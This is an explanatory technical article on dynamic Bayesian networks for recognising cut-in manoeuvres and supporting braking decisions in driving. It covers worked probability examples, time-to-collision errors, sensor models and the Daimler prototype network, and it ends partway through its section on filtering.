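# Dynamic Bayesian networks for real-time safety decisions in driving

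## What is a dynamic Bayesian network, and how does it link one moment to the next?

A dynamic Bayesian network is a probability model of a situation that changes over time and that sensors only partly measure. It repeats a graph of variables for each successive moment and links each moment to the next. From a stream of noisy measurements, it continually updates an estimate of things that no sensor measures. Speech recognition and machinery monitoring both use such models. In driving, the model usually estimates another driver's intention, and it must do so early enough for a car to warn its driver or brake.

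The ego vehicle, the car whose system must make the decision, is doing 110 km/h in the left lane of a two-lane motorway. Another car is 25 metres ahead in the right lane, doing 80 km/h, and in one camera frame its left side appears 30 centimetres from the lane marking. Its driver may have just begun a cut-in, which is a move into the space ahead of the ego vehicle. The frame fits equally well a driver who is steering a little carelessly or leaving room for a lorry on the hard shoulder. The car could also be in the middle of its lane, if the camera has detected the marking in the wrong place. Better processing of that single frame cannot separate these cases, because they differ mainly in what happens before and after it.

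Wellman and Russell (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Reasoning for Traffic Monitoring and Vehicle Control*, make the general point that a controller has to maintain estimates and update them. It cannot decide on the latest reading alone, because readings of position and speed are noisy and incomplete, and intentions may not be measurable at all. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, also includes a duration. In the 2021 text that Lexploria reproduces (later amendments exist), the cut-in requirement applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

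### A Bayesian network for a single moment

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables connected by arrows, with no directed cycles. Each variable has a probability distribution given its parents, which are the variables whose arrows point to it. A network for the drifting car at a single moment needs only three variables. The driver's intention is either to keep the lane or to cut in. The lateral speed is either steady or drifting towards the ego vehicle's lane. The lateral offset, the car's sideways position in its lane, is either central or close to the marking. Arrows run from the intention to both the speed and the offset, since the driver's intention affects how the car moves.

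Each variable then needs a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of the variable's values for every combination of its parents' values. The numbers below are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Driver keeps the lane | Driver intends to cut in |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this intention before any measurement | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability that the car drifts towards the ego lane | 0.10 | 0.70 |
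| Probability that the car is close to the marking | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The joint distribution, which gives the probability of every complete combination of values, is the product of these tables:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid \mathrm{Pa}(X_i))$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}(X_i)$ stands for the parents of $X_i$. For the drifting car, the formula becomes $P(I)\,P(V\mid I)\,P(O\mid I)$, where $I$ is intention, $V$ is lateral speed and $O$ is lateral offset.

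Now suppose that the sensors report a car that is drifting and close to the marking. These two values are the evidence. The intention is a hidden variable: nobody observes it, and the network has to infer it. The tables run from intention to movement, and the question runs the other way. Bayes' theorem reverses the direction:

$$P(I\mid V,O)=\frac{P(V,O\mid I)\,P(I)}{P(V,O)}$$

For an intended cut-in, the numerator is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.021. For lane keeping, it is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.019. The denominator is their sum, 0.040, so the two suspicious readings raise the probability of a cut-in from 5 per cent to 0.021 / 0.040, or 52.5 per cent. That is a large increase, but still a poor basis for braking on a motorway. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If only 2 drivers in 100 were about to cut in, the same readings would give 30 per cent.

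The graph also reduces how many numbers the model needs. A full table for three yes-or-no variables has seven independent entries, while the network above needs five. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. Oza's *Probabilistic Models of Driver Behavior* gives a textbook example about a burglar alarm, in which a network of five variables needs 10 numbers instead of 31. In general, a full table for $n$ yes-or-no variables needs $2^n-1$ numbers, but a network where no variable has more than $k$ parents needs at most about $n2^k$. For twenty variables with at most three parents each, the network needs at most 160 numbers, while the full table needs more than a million.

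The saving comes from leaving out arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption. The three-node network has no arrow between speed and offset, so it treats them as independent once the intention is fixed. This is not quite true of a moving car, since a car that has drifted for a second is near the marking as a result. One could add an arrow between the two, but it is better to connect the speed at one moment with the offset at the next, which a network for a single moment cannot do.

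Larger static networks (networks that describe one moment and keep no memory of earlier ones) can also use facts about the surroundings. Wellman and Russell give an example from a network for recognising manoeuvres, which covered a few stages of a manoeuvre rather than a continuous stream of readings. An observer drives in the middle of three lanes and the car behind moves into the right lane. The network puts the probability of a simple lane shift at 0.64 and that of overtaking at 0.35. Adding the fact that a third car blocks the left lane raises the probability of overtaking to 0.53, and adding that there are no other cars nearby raises it to 0.61, although the car behind has done nothing new. These figures follow from the researchers' assumptions about drivers, such as a preference for passing on the left, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not measure its accuracy.

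### Time-to-collision

Sideways movement bears on whether the other car is coming over. How much that matters depends on the room that remains, and the usual measure of this is time-to-collision: the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed, if both keep their present speed. Euro NCAP, the European consumer body that crash-tests new cars, defines it in its test protocol by the same assumption of unchanged speeds. In symbols,

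$$\mathrm{TTC}=-\frac{R}{\dot R}$$

where $R$ is the gap and $\dot R$ its rate of change, negative while the gap shrinks. In the motorway example the closing speed is 110 − 80 = 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, and the gap is 25 metres. The time-to-collision is therefore 3.0 seconds.

Time-to-collision is easy to compute, but it exists only when the gap is closing. *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017) identified 403,581 lane changes in front of another vehicle in more than two million miles of recorded driving by 98 cars. Its statistical models used the 173,692 (43 per cent) in which the gap was shrinking. A finite time-to-collision may therefore be unavailable for most ordinary lane changes, and a network that takes it as evidence needs some way to represent its absence.

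The constant-speed assumption is the other weakness. Raiyn (2025), in *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics*, argues that the measure becomes less useful when relative speeds fluctuate or cars change lanes abruptly, and a cut-in often involves both. If the driver in the example brakes at 3 metres per second squared while pulling over, the time-to-collision falls from 3.0 seconds to about 2.2. If the other car stays in its own lane, the ego vehicle will drive past it without a collision, whatever the quotient is. Time-to-collision measures how urgent the situation is if the paths meet, but whether they will meet is uncertain.

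### From one slice to many

A dynamic Bayesian network repeats a network like the three-node one at successive moments, and each copy is called a time slice. *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Talluri, Madsen and Weidl, 2025) describes a cut-in model with this structure. A static network represents the state at one instant, and links between consecutive slices make the model dynamic. Each slice receives new evidence, such as positions, speeds and time-to-collision.

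The name is slightly misleading, because "dynamic" refers to the changing system that the network describes, while the graph stays the same. The documentation of BNT (2001), a software toolbox for Bayesian networks, says that "temporal Bayesian network" would have been a better term, but the older one had stuck.

A dynamic Bayesian network has three parts. The initial slice gives the probabilities of the hidden variables when the system starts tracking the other car. The transition model gives the probability of the next state given the present one. The sensor model gives the probability of a reading given the true value, which accounts for measurement error. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Murphy's doctoral thesis (2002), represents these parts with two graphs. The first is an ordinary Bayesian network for the initial slice. The second is a two-slice network in which every variable at time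 $t$ has its parents either in the same slice or in the one before. Repeating the second graph extends the network to any length.

Write $X_t$ for the hidden variables at time $t$ and $Y_t$ for the readings. The joint distribution over $T$ slices is then

$$P(X_{1:T},Y_{1:T})=P(X_1)\,P(Y_1\mid X_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}P(X_t\mid X_{t-1})\,P(Y_t\mid X_t)$$

It is the same product of tables as before, only longer.

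The made-up numbers can illustrate the effect of the extra factors. Suppose the hidden variable is the intention alone, and the readings are speed and offset. A driver who intends to cut in still intends it at the next slice with probability 0.98, and a driver who is keeping the lane forms that intention with probability 0.01. The sensors report "drifting and close to the marking" twice in a row. The product for an intention to cut in at both slices is 0.05 × 0.42 × 0.98 × 0.42, about 0.0086. For lane keeping at both slices, it is 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.02, about 0.0004. The odds in favor of an intention to cut in were 1.1 to 1 after the first slice, and between these two histories they are now 23 to 1.

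That jump may be too large, because the formula treats the second pair of readings as independent of the first once the intention is fixed. If a badly worn lane marking shifted the measured offset by the same amount in both frames, the second frame added much less evidence than the formula counts, and 23 to 1 is too high.

### The two assumptions behind the links

The short product rests on the first-order Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present one, or $P(X_{t+1}\mid X_t,X_{t-1},\dots)=P(X_{t+1}\mid X_t)$. The modeller must therefore choose state variables that contain everything from the past that still matters. Lateral offset alone is not enough, because a car 30 centimetres from the marking may be moving towards it or away from it. Adding lateral speed makes the assumption much more reasonable. Murphy notes that, more generally, if the next state depends on the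 last two, one can define a larger state that contains both.

Intentions are harder to model than offsets. A driver who has been behind a slow lorry for a minute is probably more likely to pull out than one who caught up with it a second ago, but a two-valued intention variable doesn't record how long the driver has waited. The duration of a manoeuvre poses a related problem, which Murphy works out in a book chapter with the same title as the thesis. If a state persists from one step to the next with probability $p$, the probability that it lasts exactly $d$ steps is $(1-p)p^{d-1}$. With $p=0.98$ and steps of 60 milliseconds, the average duration is 3 seconds, which sounds sensible for a lane change. But the most probable duration is one step, or 60 milliseconds, which is too short for any car to change lanes. Adding a variable that counts down the remaining duration fixes this, but makes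 the state larger and the calculation slower.

The second assumption is stationarity. The transition probabilities do not change over time:

$$P(X_{t+1}\mid X_t)=P(X_t\mid X_{t-1})$$

for the same pair of values. The car may of course speed up, drift and brake. What stays fixed is the rule that relates each state to the next. Without it every slice would need its own table, and nobody could write a model for a drive of unknown length. The assumption is doubtful where the rule itself depends on conditions, as when traffic thickens before a motorway exit and drivers change lanes more readily. The usual remedy, which the BNT documentation also suggests, is an additional hidden variable for the current regime, so that the network has one set of transition probabilities for each. Somebody then has to think of the regimes in advance.

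A transition table is tied to a particular step length. A 0.98 probability of staying in the same state at each step means an average stay of 3 seconds with 60-millisecond steps, but only 2.1 seconds with 42-millisecond steps. If the camera's frame rate increases and the table stays the same, the modeled drivers change state sooner.

### A fixed window or a running belief

Each new frame adds a slice, so a ten-minute drive at 60 milliseconds per frame would produce 10,000 slices. There are two ways to keep the network manageable.

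Unrolling means laying out a fixed number of slices as one large static network and entering the evidence for all of them. Talluri and colleagues use 15 slices at ten updates per second, which covers 1.5 seconds of traffic. The alternative is to carry forward only the belief state, the probability distribution over the hidden variables given all evidence so far. When a new reading arrives, the system combines it with the old belief state and the transition model to get the new belief state, then discards the old one, a step Murphy calls "rollup". Memory and computing time per step stay constant however long the drive lasts.

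If its assumptions hold, rollup loses no information needed for prediction or control. Murphy cites a 1965 proof that the belief state is sufficient for both, provided the hidden state is rich enough. Under the Markov assumption, the current distribution over intention, speed and offset already contains everything the earlier frames can contribute. A fixed window loses any evidence older than its first slice, unless that slice starts from a belief carried over from before. For example, in a 1.5-second window, a car that began to drift two seconds ago, paused and then resumed would look the same as a car that had only just started to drift.

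A window that keeps several slices in memory lets later readings correct the estimate of an earlier moment. Murphy simulated an object moving across a plane for 15 steps. The mean squared error of the estimated position was 4.9 when each estimate used only the readings up to that moment, and 3.2 when it used the whole sequence. This gain matters less for a braking decision, which depends on the newest moment. No later readings exist for that moment, so the two estimates are the same. Later readings are more useful for fitting a model to recorded drives.

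### Sideways motion at Daimler

A working transition model from a real car makes this less abstract. Weidl, Madsen and colleagues, in *Situation Awareness and Early Recognition of Traffic Maneuvers*, a 2016 conference paper from the carmaker Daimler and its partners, describe a network that ran on a prototype vehicle in motorway traffic. One fragment of it follows the sideways movement of a single car through the lateral offset $O$, the lateral speed $V$ and the lateral acceleration $A$. The links from one slice to the next are three equations:

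$$O_t\sim N(O_{t-1}+V_{t-1}\,\Delta t,\ \sigma_O^2)$$

$$V_t\sim N(V_{t-1}+A_{t-1}\,\Delta t,\ \sigma_V^2)$$

$$A_t\sim N(A_{t-1},\ \sigma_A^2)$$

The notation $N(\mu,\sigma^2)$ stands for a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred at $\mu$ with a width set by the variance $\sigma^2$. The step $\Delta t$ is 42 or 60 milliseconds, depending on the camera. Each equation combines basic physics with uncertainty. The expected new offset is the old offset plus the distance covered, the expected new speed is the old speed plus the change due to acceleration, and the expected new acceleration is the same as the old. Nobody observes the true centres of these curves, so Weidl and colleagues took them from physical models.

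For example, a car is 0.80 metres from the lane centre towards the marking, moving in that direction at 0.50 metres per second and accelerating at 0.20 metres per second squared. After 60 milliseconds, the bell curve for the offset is centred at 0.83 metres and the one for the sideways speed at 0.512 metres per second. The offset calculation leaves out the distance that the acceleration adds within the step, but this is less than half a millimetre and the variance allows for it.

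The links between slices help the network detect a drift as small as three centimetres per frame. Suppose the camera's offset readings have a typical error of 10 centimetres, which hides the movement between two frames. Subtracting one raw reading from the next and dividing by 0.06 seconds would give a speed with a typical error of about 2.4 metres per second, nearly five times the drift speed. Over a second, however, the car moves more than half a metre, and the network's equations combine evidence about its slowly changing speed from some seventeen frames. A single outlying frame shifts the estimate only a little because it fits badly with the prediction from previous slices. But a steady run of small displacements in one direction has no good explanation except that the car is leaving its lane.

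How far one frame can shift the estimate depends on the variances. Small variances mean that cars are expected to follow the predicted path closely, so the estimate is smooth but slow to register a sudden swerve. Large variances let the estimate follow the swerve, but it then follows the camera noise too. The network's structure also adds a short delay, because a change in acceleration affects the speed one slice later and the offset two slices later, or 120 milliseconds with the slower camera.

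The fragment has one more variable, a true-or-false hypothesis called lateral evidence. Its probability rises along an S-shaped curve as the car nears the marking and its sideways speed grows. This variable feeds into the rest of the network, which has a parallel fragment for the distance, relative speed and relative acceleration between a car and the one in front. The parts that check for free space in the target lane remained static because the car's computer had too little time and memory to run them as dynamic networks.

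### Older relatives and origins

On their own, and with Gaussian sensor errors, the three equations form the model behind a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking aircraft and missiles. A Kalman filter is the special case of a dynamic Bayesian network in which all hidden variables are continuous and every relation is linear with Gaussian noise. A hidden Markov model is another special case, with a single discrete hidden variable, such as an intention with a handful of possible values, and one table of transition probabilities.

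The general form matters for driving because each special case has a limitation in traffic. A Gaussian has a single peak. In Wellman and Russell's example, a car approaching debris on the road will swerve left or right, but a prediction with one peak would have to place it somewhere in between, quite possibly on top of the debris. A network with a discrete variable for the choice of side can have two peaks. Hidden Markov models can become very large. If four neighbouring drivers each have three possible intentions, a single hidden variable needs 81 values to cover the combinations, and its transition table has 6,561 entries. Four separate variables, each dependent only on its own previous value, need four tables of nine entries. The calculations do not shrink in the same proportion, because evidence that bears on several drivers at once makes the estimates of their intentions depend on one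 another.

The idea predates its use in cars. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation*, found that a probabilistic network could encode both what causes what and how long facts tend to stay true. Kanazawa later worked with Stuart Russell at Berkeley on a joint project with Michael Wellman's group at Michigan, described in its 1995 report as the first application of such networks to traffic monitoring. It gave every tracked vehicle its own network, with variables for position, speed and intentions such as changing lane or slowing down. The same work led to a proposal for an automated taxi. In *The BATmobile* (BAT stands for Bayesian automated taxi), Forbes, Huang and colleagues (1995) put a dynamic network at the centre of a system meant to cope with sensor noise, sensor failure and unpredictable drivers. Their taxi handled a variety of difficult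 situations, but only in simulation. Oza's follow-up report used networks learned from simulated traffic, so that the BATmobile might anticipate another car cutting in front of it. Wellman and Russell expected the techniques to be useful eventually for collision avoidance, but thought that the necessary in-vehicle sensors would not be widely available in the near term; two decades later, the Daimler prototype had a radar and a stereo camera.

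## How do position, speed and time-to-collision enter the network?

The Daimler prototype was a Mercedes E400 with three radar systems and a stereo camera behind the windscreen. *Optimization and Machine Learning in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Wang, 2017), a master's thesis from the same project, describes the sensors' limits. The camera records a frame about every 60 milliseconds and detects vehicles up to 60 metres away. The radar measures every 66 milliseconds and reaches 200 metres. Radar cannot detect lane markings, but it can often detect a car hidden behind another one, which the camera cannot.

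A Kalman filter fuses the camera and radar streams, and the software also has to align them in time. When a camera frame arrives, the latest radar reading may be up to 66 milliseconds old. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 0.66 metres in that time.

Neither sensor measures lateral offset directly. Kasper, Weidl and colleagues (2012), in *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks for Detection of Lane Change Maneuvers*, describe the lane marking by a cubic curve, calculate the car's shortest distance from it and subtract half the car's width. To get the lateral speed, they rotate the car's velocity into the direction of the lane. At 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), an error of one degree in the lane angle makes a car driving straight appear to move sideways at 0.39 metres per second, close to the 0.5 metres per second of a real drift. At a distance of 25 metres, the same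 error also shifts the offset by 0.44 metres.

### True value, noise level, measured value

Weidl and colleagues represent each such quantity by three nodes: the true value, the noise level and the measured value. Arrows run from the first two to the measured value, because the car's real position and the sensor's error together produce the reading. The measured value $S_m$ follows a bell curve around the true value $S_\mu$, with a width set by the noise variance $S_\sigma^2$:

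$$P(S_m\mid S_\mu,S_\sigma^2)=N(S_\mu,\,S_\sigma^2)$$

In the sensor model, the software enters the measured value and its noise level as evidence at every cycle, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate a distribution over the true value. The noise level comes from the Kalman filter, which calculates a variance along with each estimate.

Suppose a reading puts the drifting car 0.30 metres from the marking, and every true distance was equally likely beforehand. The probability that the car is really within 0.20 metres of the marking is 16 per cent if the typical error is 0.10 metres, and 31 per cent if it is 0.20 metres. The rest of the network uses the whole distribution of possible true distances. One version of the model in *Optimizing Bayesian Networks for Recognition of Driving Maneuvers* (Weidl, Madsen and colleagues, 2014) averages the S-shaped curve for lateral evidence over all possible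 true offsets, weighting each by its probability. A noisy reading therefore usually leads to a less extreme conclusion than a precise reading of the same value.

The bell curve describes ordinary jitter well but large errors poorly. If the camera mistakes a seam in the asphalt for the lane marking, the offset may be wrong by a metre. With a typical error of 0.10 metres, the model treats such a reading as practically impossible. Because it has no state for a worthless reading, it can only attribute the reading to a real movement of the car. The 2014 paper calls the noise node "sensor fault", but the node can only represent a fault by widening the bell curve.

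### Intervals or continuous values

A distance node can hold either a list of intervals or a continuous value. Talluri and colleagues use intervals for the lateral quantities in their cut-in model. The true lateral distance runs from −2.0 to 2.0 metres in steps of 0.1, and the true lateral speed runs from −1.9 to 0.5 metres per second in steps of 0.1. The noise level has four intervals, the highest from 0.1 to 0.2.

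Dividing a reading into intervals discards any change within an interval. With intervals of 0.1 metres and ten updates a second, a car drifting at 0.5 metres per second moves 0.05 metres per update, so the reading changes interval only at every second update. Rounding to 0.1 metres also adds an error with a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.029 metres. This hardly matters if the sensor's typical error is 0.10 metres, because the combined error is 0.104 metres. With a sensor accurate to 0.02 metres, the rounding error would be larger than the sensor's.

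The choice of intervals significantly affects the model's accuracy, its speed and how easily people can interpret it (Chen, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, *Learning Discrete Bayesian Networks from Continuous Data*, 2015). *Nonuniform Dynamic Discretization in Hybrid Networks* (2013) reports much greater accuracy from uneven intervals than from the same number of even ones. For lateral offset, it makes sense to use narrower intervals close to the lane marking, where a few centimetres change the conclusion. To save memory, the Daimler group used uneven intervals to cut the number of states per node from 32 to 16, and still met its target for recognition performance.

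Weidl and colleagues also tried a continuous Gaussian node for the measured value, which avoids rounding the reading. The results were almost the same, only slightly more concentrated around the measurement. In addition, they removed the noise node and set the filter's variance directly as a parameter in each cycle. With intervals, the model had used the midpoint of the interval instead of the actual value.

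The standard method for exact calculation with Gaussian nodes requires linear relations between them and does not allow a discrete node to have a continuous parent. *Nonuniform Dynamic Discretization in Hybrid Networks* gives the example of a fire alarm, which is either on or off but depends on the concentration of smoke. Similarly, the hypothesis that a car is leaving its lane is either true or false but depends on offset and speed, which are continuous.

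The Daimler group got around this restriction by keeping the true values discrete and moving the S-shaped curve into function nodes, which calculate a number after the probabilities have been updated. Function nodes pass information forwards only, so a high probability of a lane change cannot correct the estimated offset through them. Lerner and Segal (2013), in *Exact Inference in Networks with Discrete Children of Continuous Parents*, removed the restriction with a more complicated algorithm that is exact apart from numerical integration.

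### Uncertain readings and missing ones

Hard evidence fixes a node at one value, while likelihood evidence gives each value a weight equal to the probability of the observation if that value were true. In Wang's example, a car can be moving sideways towards the marking, straight ahead, or sideways away from the marking, with prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. An uncertain measurement supplies the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each prior by its weight gives 0.18, 0.12 and 0.03, and dividing these by their sum of 0.33 gives the updated probabilities of 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09.

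Whether a measurement enters as hard or uncertain evidence changes the network's conclusion. In Wang's small network, the probability of lateral evidence for a lane change is 0.365 before any measurement. Hard evidence for movement towards the lane marking raises it to 0.65, while the uncertain measurement raises it only to 0.49.

Wang calls likelihood evidence "soft", but *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) reserves "soft evidence" for a probability distribution that replaces the old belief about the node. With Wang's prior, the two readings of the same three numbers give similar results. But suppose that 90 per cent of cars drive straight ahead and 5 per cent move in each direction. As likelihoods, the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then raise the probability of movement towards the marking from 5 to about 10 per cent, whereas as a replacement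 distribution they raise it to 60 per cent. Anyone who connects an image classifier to the network has to find out which kind of number the classifier produces.

For ordinary sensors, the three-node pattern removes the need to choose between hard and likelihood evidence, because hard evidence on the measured value has the same effect as likelihood evidence on the true value, with weights taken from the bell curve. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) describes Judea Pearl's general method as adding a child node to the uncertain variable. Here, the measured value is that child. This equivalence probably explains why Kasper and colleagues describe their computed features as soft evidence, while *Surrounding-aware, Early and Accurate Recognition of Maneuvers in Real Highway Traffic* (Weidl, 2018) enters computed features and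 their variances as hard evidence.

When a reading is missing, the software enters nothing for that node and sums over all its possible values. In the made-up network for the drifting car, drift and closeness to the marking together gave a 52.5 per cent probability of a cut-in. Without the offset, the drift alone gives 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.095), or 27 per cent. A static network uses its prior for the missing quantity, while a dynamic network uses the prediction from the previous slice, which becomes less certain with each frame that has no reading.

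Summing out a missing measurement is correct only if the reason it is missing has nothing to do with the traffic. A car often disappears from the camera because a lorry has moved in front of it, so the gap itself carries information about the traffic. The 2016 Daimler network goes further by applying a rule that a car will stay in its lane if the sensors detect no vehicle in front of it, since its driver has no reason to overtake. Weidl and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle in front may be missing only because perception was poor or the vehicle was out of range. In those cases the rule treats a missed detection as evidence against a cut-in, whereas leaving the node empty would not.

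### The error in a time-to-collision

Time-to-collision has no sensor of its own here. The software divides the gap $s$ by the closing speed $v$, and both contain errors. The 2016 paper gives the method for any time of the form $t=s/v$. The derivative with respect to the gap is $1/v$, and with respect to the speed it is $-s/v^2$. Multiplying each by the error in its quantity, $\Delta s$ or $\Delta v$, and adding the squares gives

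$$\delta t=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta s}{v}\right)^2+\left(\frac{s\,\Delta v}{v^2}\right)^2}$$

Take a gap of 20 metres, with errors of 0.5 metres in the gap and 0.5 metres per second in the closing speed.

| Closing speed | Time-to-collision | Error due to the gap | Error due to the speed | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2 s | 0.05 s | 0.10 s | 0.11 s |
| 5 m/s | 4 s | 0.10 s | 0.40 s | 0.41 s |
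| 2 m/s | 10 s | 0.25 s | 2.50 s | 2.51 s |

The error grows more than twentyfold across the three rows, even though the sensors are the same. Most of it comes from the speed measurement, whose contribution depends on the square of $v$. A radar that halved the error in the gap would barely reduce the error in the last row. Time-to-collision is most precise when a collision is close. The noise node needs a new value in each cycle, because using the same noise level for every time-to-collision would give long ones far too much weight.

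The formula assumes that the errors in gap and speed are independent, which is doubtful when one filter estimates both. It also gives a symmetrical error for the time-to-collision, although the real error is lopsided. If the closing speed in the last row is really 1.5 metres per second, the time is 13.3 seconds, and if it is 2.5, the time is 8 seconds. A bell curve centred on 10 seconds fits this lopsided error badly, and the fit gets worse as the closing speed approaches zero.

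A more basic mistake is to treat the distance between the two cars' positions as the gap between them. *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) subtracts a vehicle length from that distance. If the 20 metres were measured from centre to centre and each car were 4.5 metres long, the true gap would be 15.5 metres, and the 2 seconds in the first row would become 1.55 seconds.

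### No closing speed, no collision time

Time-to-collision, the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed, is undefined when both drive at the same speed. If the car in front is faster, the result is negative, which would place the collision in the past. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, sets the value to infinity whenever the predicted paths do not meet. This is a sensible definition, but a node with intervals needs a state for infinity, and a Gaussian node cannot represent it.

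Talluri and colleagues set time-to-collision to zero when the denominator in its formula is zero. The printed formula has a difference of positions in the denominator, presumably a misprint for a difference of speeds. Their model counts a situation as safe only if time-to-collision exceeds a critical time, which they set to 2 seconds. Two cars 100 metres apart at identical speeds would therefore count as unsafe, unless another part of the model catches the case. This errs on the side of caution but could cause needless braking. *TASC* (2026), on service robots among pedestrians, has a neater solution. It divides time-to-collision by a horizon of 5 seconds and caps the result at 1, so 1 means no threat within the horizon. The cap discards the difference between 6 seconds and 60, which rarely matters for an immediate decision.

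Even when time-to-collision is defined, assuming constant speed can make it too long, as with the braking driver in the motorway example. Kasper and colleagues include relative acceleration when they calculate how soon a neighbouring car will occupy a given space, but a usable estimate of acceleration is harder to get than one of speed.

*AI2-Active Safety* (2025) finds the opposite error on motorways, where about 3 per cent of the constant-speed values in its data fell below 5 seconds. It considers this far too many given how rare crashes are. The comparison is not quite fair, because a time-to-collision describes what would happen if nobody reacted, and drivers nearly always do. But a network would overestimate crash risk in the same way if its tables treated every short value as a probable crash.

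The measure also ignores sideways movement. Eggert and Puphal (2017), in *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support*, object that it applies only to movement along one line and assumes a collision will happen. They replace it with the time at which two road users come closest and their distance at that moment. In the motorway example, the other car is 25 metres ahead and the ego vehicle is closing at 8.3 metres per second. Suppose the cars' centre lines are 3 metres apart. If the other car keeps straight, the closest approach comes after 3.0 seconds at a distance of 3 metres, and the ego vehicle passes safely. If it drifts towards the ego vehicle's path at 0.5 metres per second, the closest approach also comes after 3.0 seconds, but at 1.5 metres, which is less than the width of a car, so the two collide.

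Eggert and Puphal compared several measures on 42 scenarios derived from 14 reconstructed German accidents. A measure based on the probability of avoiding an accident in the next few seconds detected crashes earliest and gave the fewest false alarms. All the measures used the same constant-speed predictions, so the improvement came from its better treatment of uncertainty and near misses. The test was small, and the researchers chose the constants themselves.

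### Counting the same reading twice

Time-to-collision is calculated from the gap and the closing speed, so entering all three as separate pieces of evidence counts the same information twice. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a situation has a prior probability of 5 per cent of being dangerous. The measured gap is three times as probable in a dangerous situation as in a harmless one, and the measured closing speed is four times as probable. If the two readings are independent given the danger, they multiply the odds by 12, and the probability rises to 39 per cent. Adding the time-to-collision as a third independent child of the same hypothesis, with a value six times as probable in a dangerous situation, raises the probability to 79 per cent without any new measurement.

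The chain rule shows the correct treatment. For a hypothesis $H$ and readings $s$, $v$ and $t=s/v$,

$$P(s,v,t\mid H)=P(s,v\mid H)\,P(t\mid s,v,H)=P(s,v\mid H)$$

Time-to-collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. Once both are known, its value is certain whether or not the situation is dangerous, so adding it as evidence doesn't change the odds of danger. In a correct graph, the true gap and true closing speed are therefore the parents of the true time-to-collision, which can in turn be a parent of the danger hypothesis. The sensor readings are evidence about the gap and closing speed. Time-to-collision gets its own evidence only if it is measured separately, for example from how fast the other car's image grows in the camera.

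Partial overlaps are harder to spot. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) describes a system for diagnosing lymph node diseases. Its designers had grouped the obviously related features but missed the subtle relations, so the system overcounted the evidence and its probabilities were too extreme. In the Daimler data, lateral offset and lateral speed are related in this way because one error in the lane angle distorts both. An extra node for the angle error, with arrows to both measured values, would represent this relation. Kasper and colleagues also give equal weight to three hypotheses about a lane change, based on position in the lane, recent path and free space, to make the result more robust if one sensor fails. But all three depend on the estimated vehicle positions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be.

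### Is there room in the gap?

The 2016 Daimler network uses speed and time-to-collision in a fragment that checks whether a car has room to change lanes. The fragment covers the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane. For each vehicle, one node represents whether the relative speed is safe and another whether the time-to-collision is safe. An OR relation combines the two nodes, so that end of the gap is probably safe if at least one of the two measures probably is. An AND relation then joins front and rear, because both ends of the gap must be safe.

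The OR relation also handles cases where time-to-collision is undefined. A vehicle ahead that is pulling away has no time-to-collision, but its speed alone makes it safe. A slower vehicle can still be safe if it is far enough away for the time-to-collision to be long. The relation is unreliable for a vehicle three metres ahead at exactly the same speed, which has a harmless relative speed and no time-to-collision but is too close. The separate fragment for free space would have to detect this case.

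For the car drifting out of the right lane, the vehicle behind in the target lane is the ego vehicle. Suppose its speed is safe with probability 0.3 and its time-to-collision is safe with probability 0.4. If the two are independent, a strict OR gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. But both depend on the same closing speed, and if the time-to-collision is safe whenever the speed is, the OR gives only 0.40. If the front is safe with probability 0.98, the whole gap is safe with probability 0.57 in the first case and 0.39 in the second, so ignoring the overlap makes the gap look safer than it is in this example.

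The network uses the result to predict what the other driver will do, on the assumption that drivers move into gaps that are large enough. A low value therefore lowers the probability of a cut-in. That is reasonable for a driver who has checked the mirror, but one who has not may pull out in front of the ego vehicle anyway.

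## What does inference compute at each time step?

Each new set of readings allows four calculations about the other car. The first gives the probability that it is cutting in now, and the second gives the probability that it will be cutting in a second from now. The third revises the estimate for an earlier moment. The fourth finds the most probable history of the whole manoeuvre. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time* (Russell and Norvig, 2002) gives their usual names. In the table, $X_t$ stands for the hidden variables at time $t$ and $y_{1:t}$ for all readings up to time $t$.

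| Output | What it gives | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Belief about the present | $P(X_t\mid y_{1:t})$ |
| Prediction | Belief about a moment $k$ steps ahead | $P(X_{t+k}\mid y_{1:t})$ |
| Smoothing | Corrected belief about a moment $k$ steps back | $P(X_{t-k}\mid y_{1:t})$ |
| Most probable sequence | The likeliest single history so far | $\arg\max_{x_{1:t}} P(x_{1:t}\mid y_{1:t})$ |

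Braking decisions have to use filtering or prediction because smoothing needs later readings, which would arrive too late. The most probable sequence of states can also be computed immediately, but it can be badly misleading about the current state.

### Predict, then update

Filtering starts from the belief state of the previous step. The first step, prediction, moves this belief forward in time without looking at the new reading:

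$$P(X_t\mid y_{1:t-1})=\sum_{x_{t-1}}P(X_t\mid x_{t-1})\,P(x_{t-1}\mid y_{1:t-1})$$

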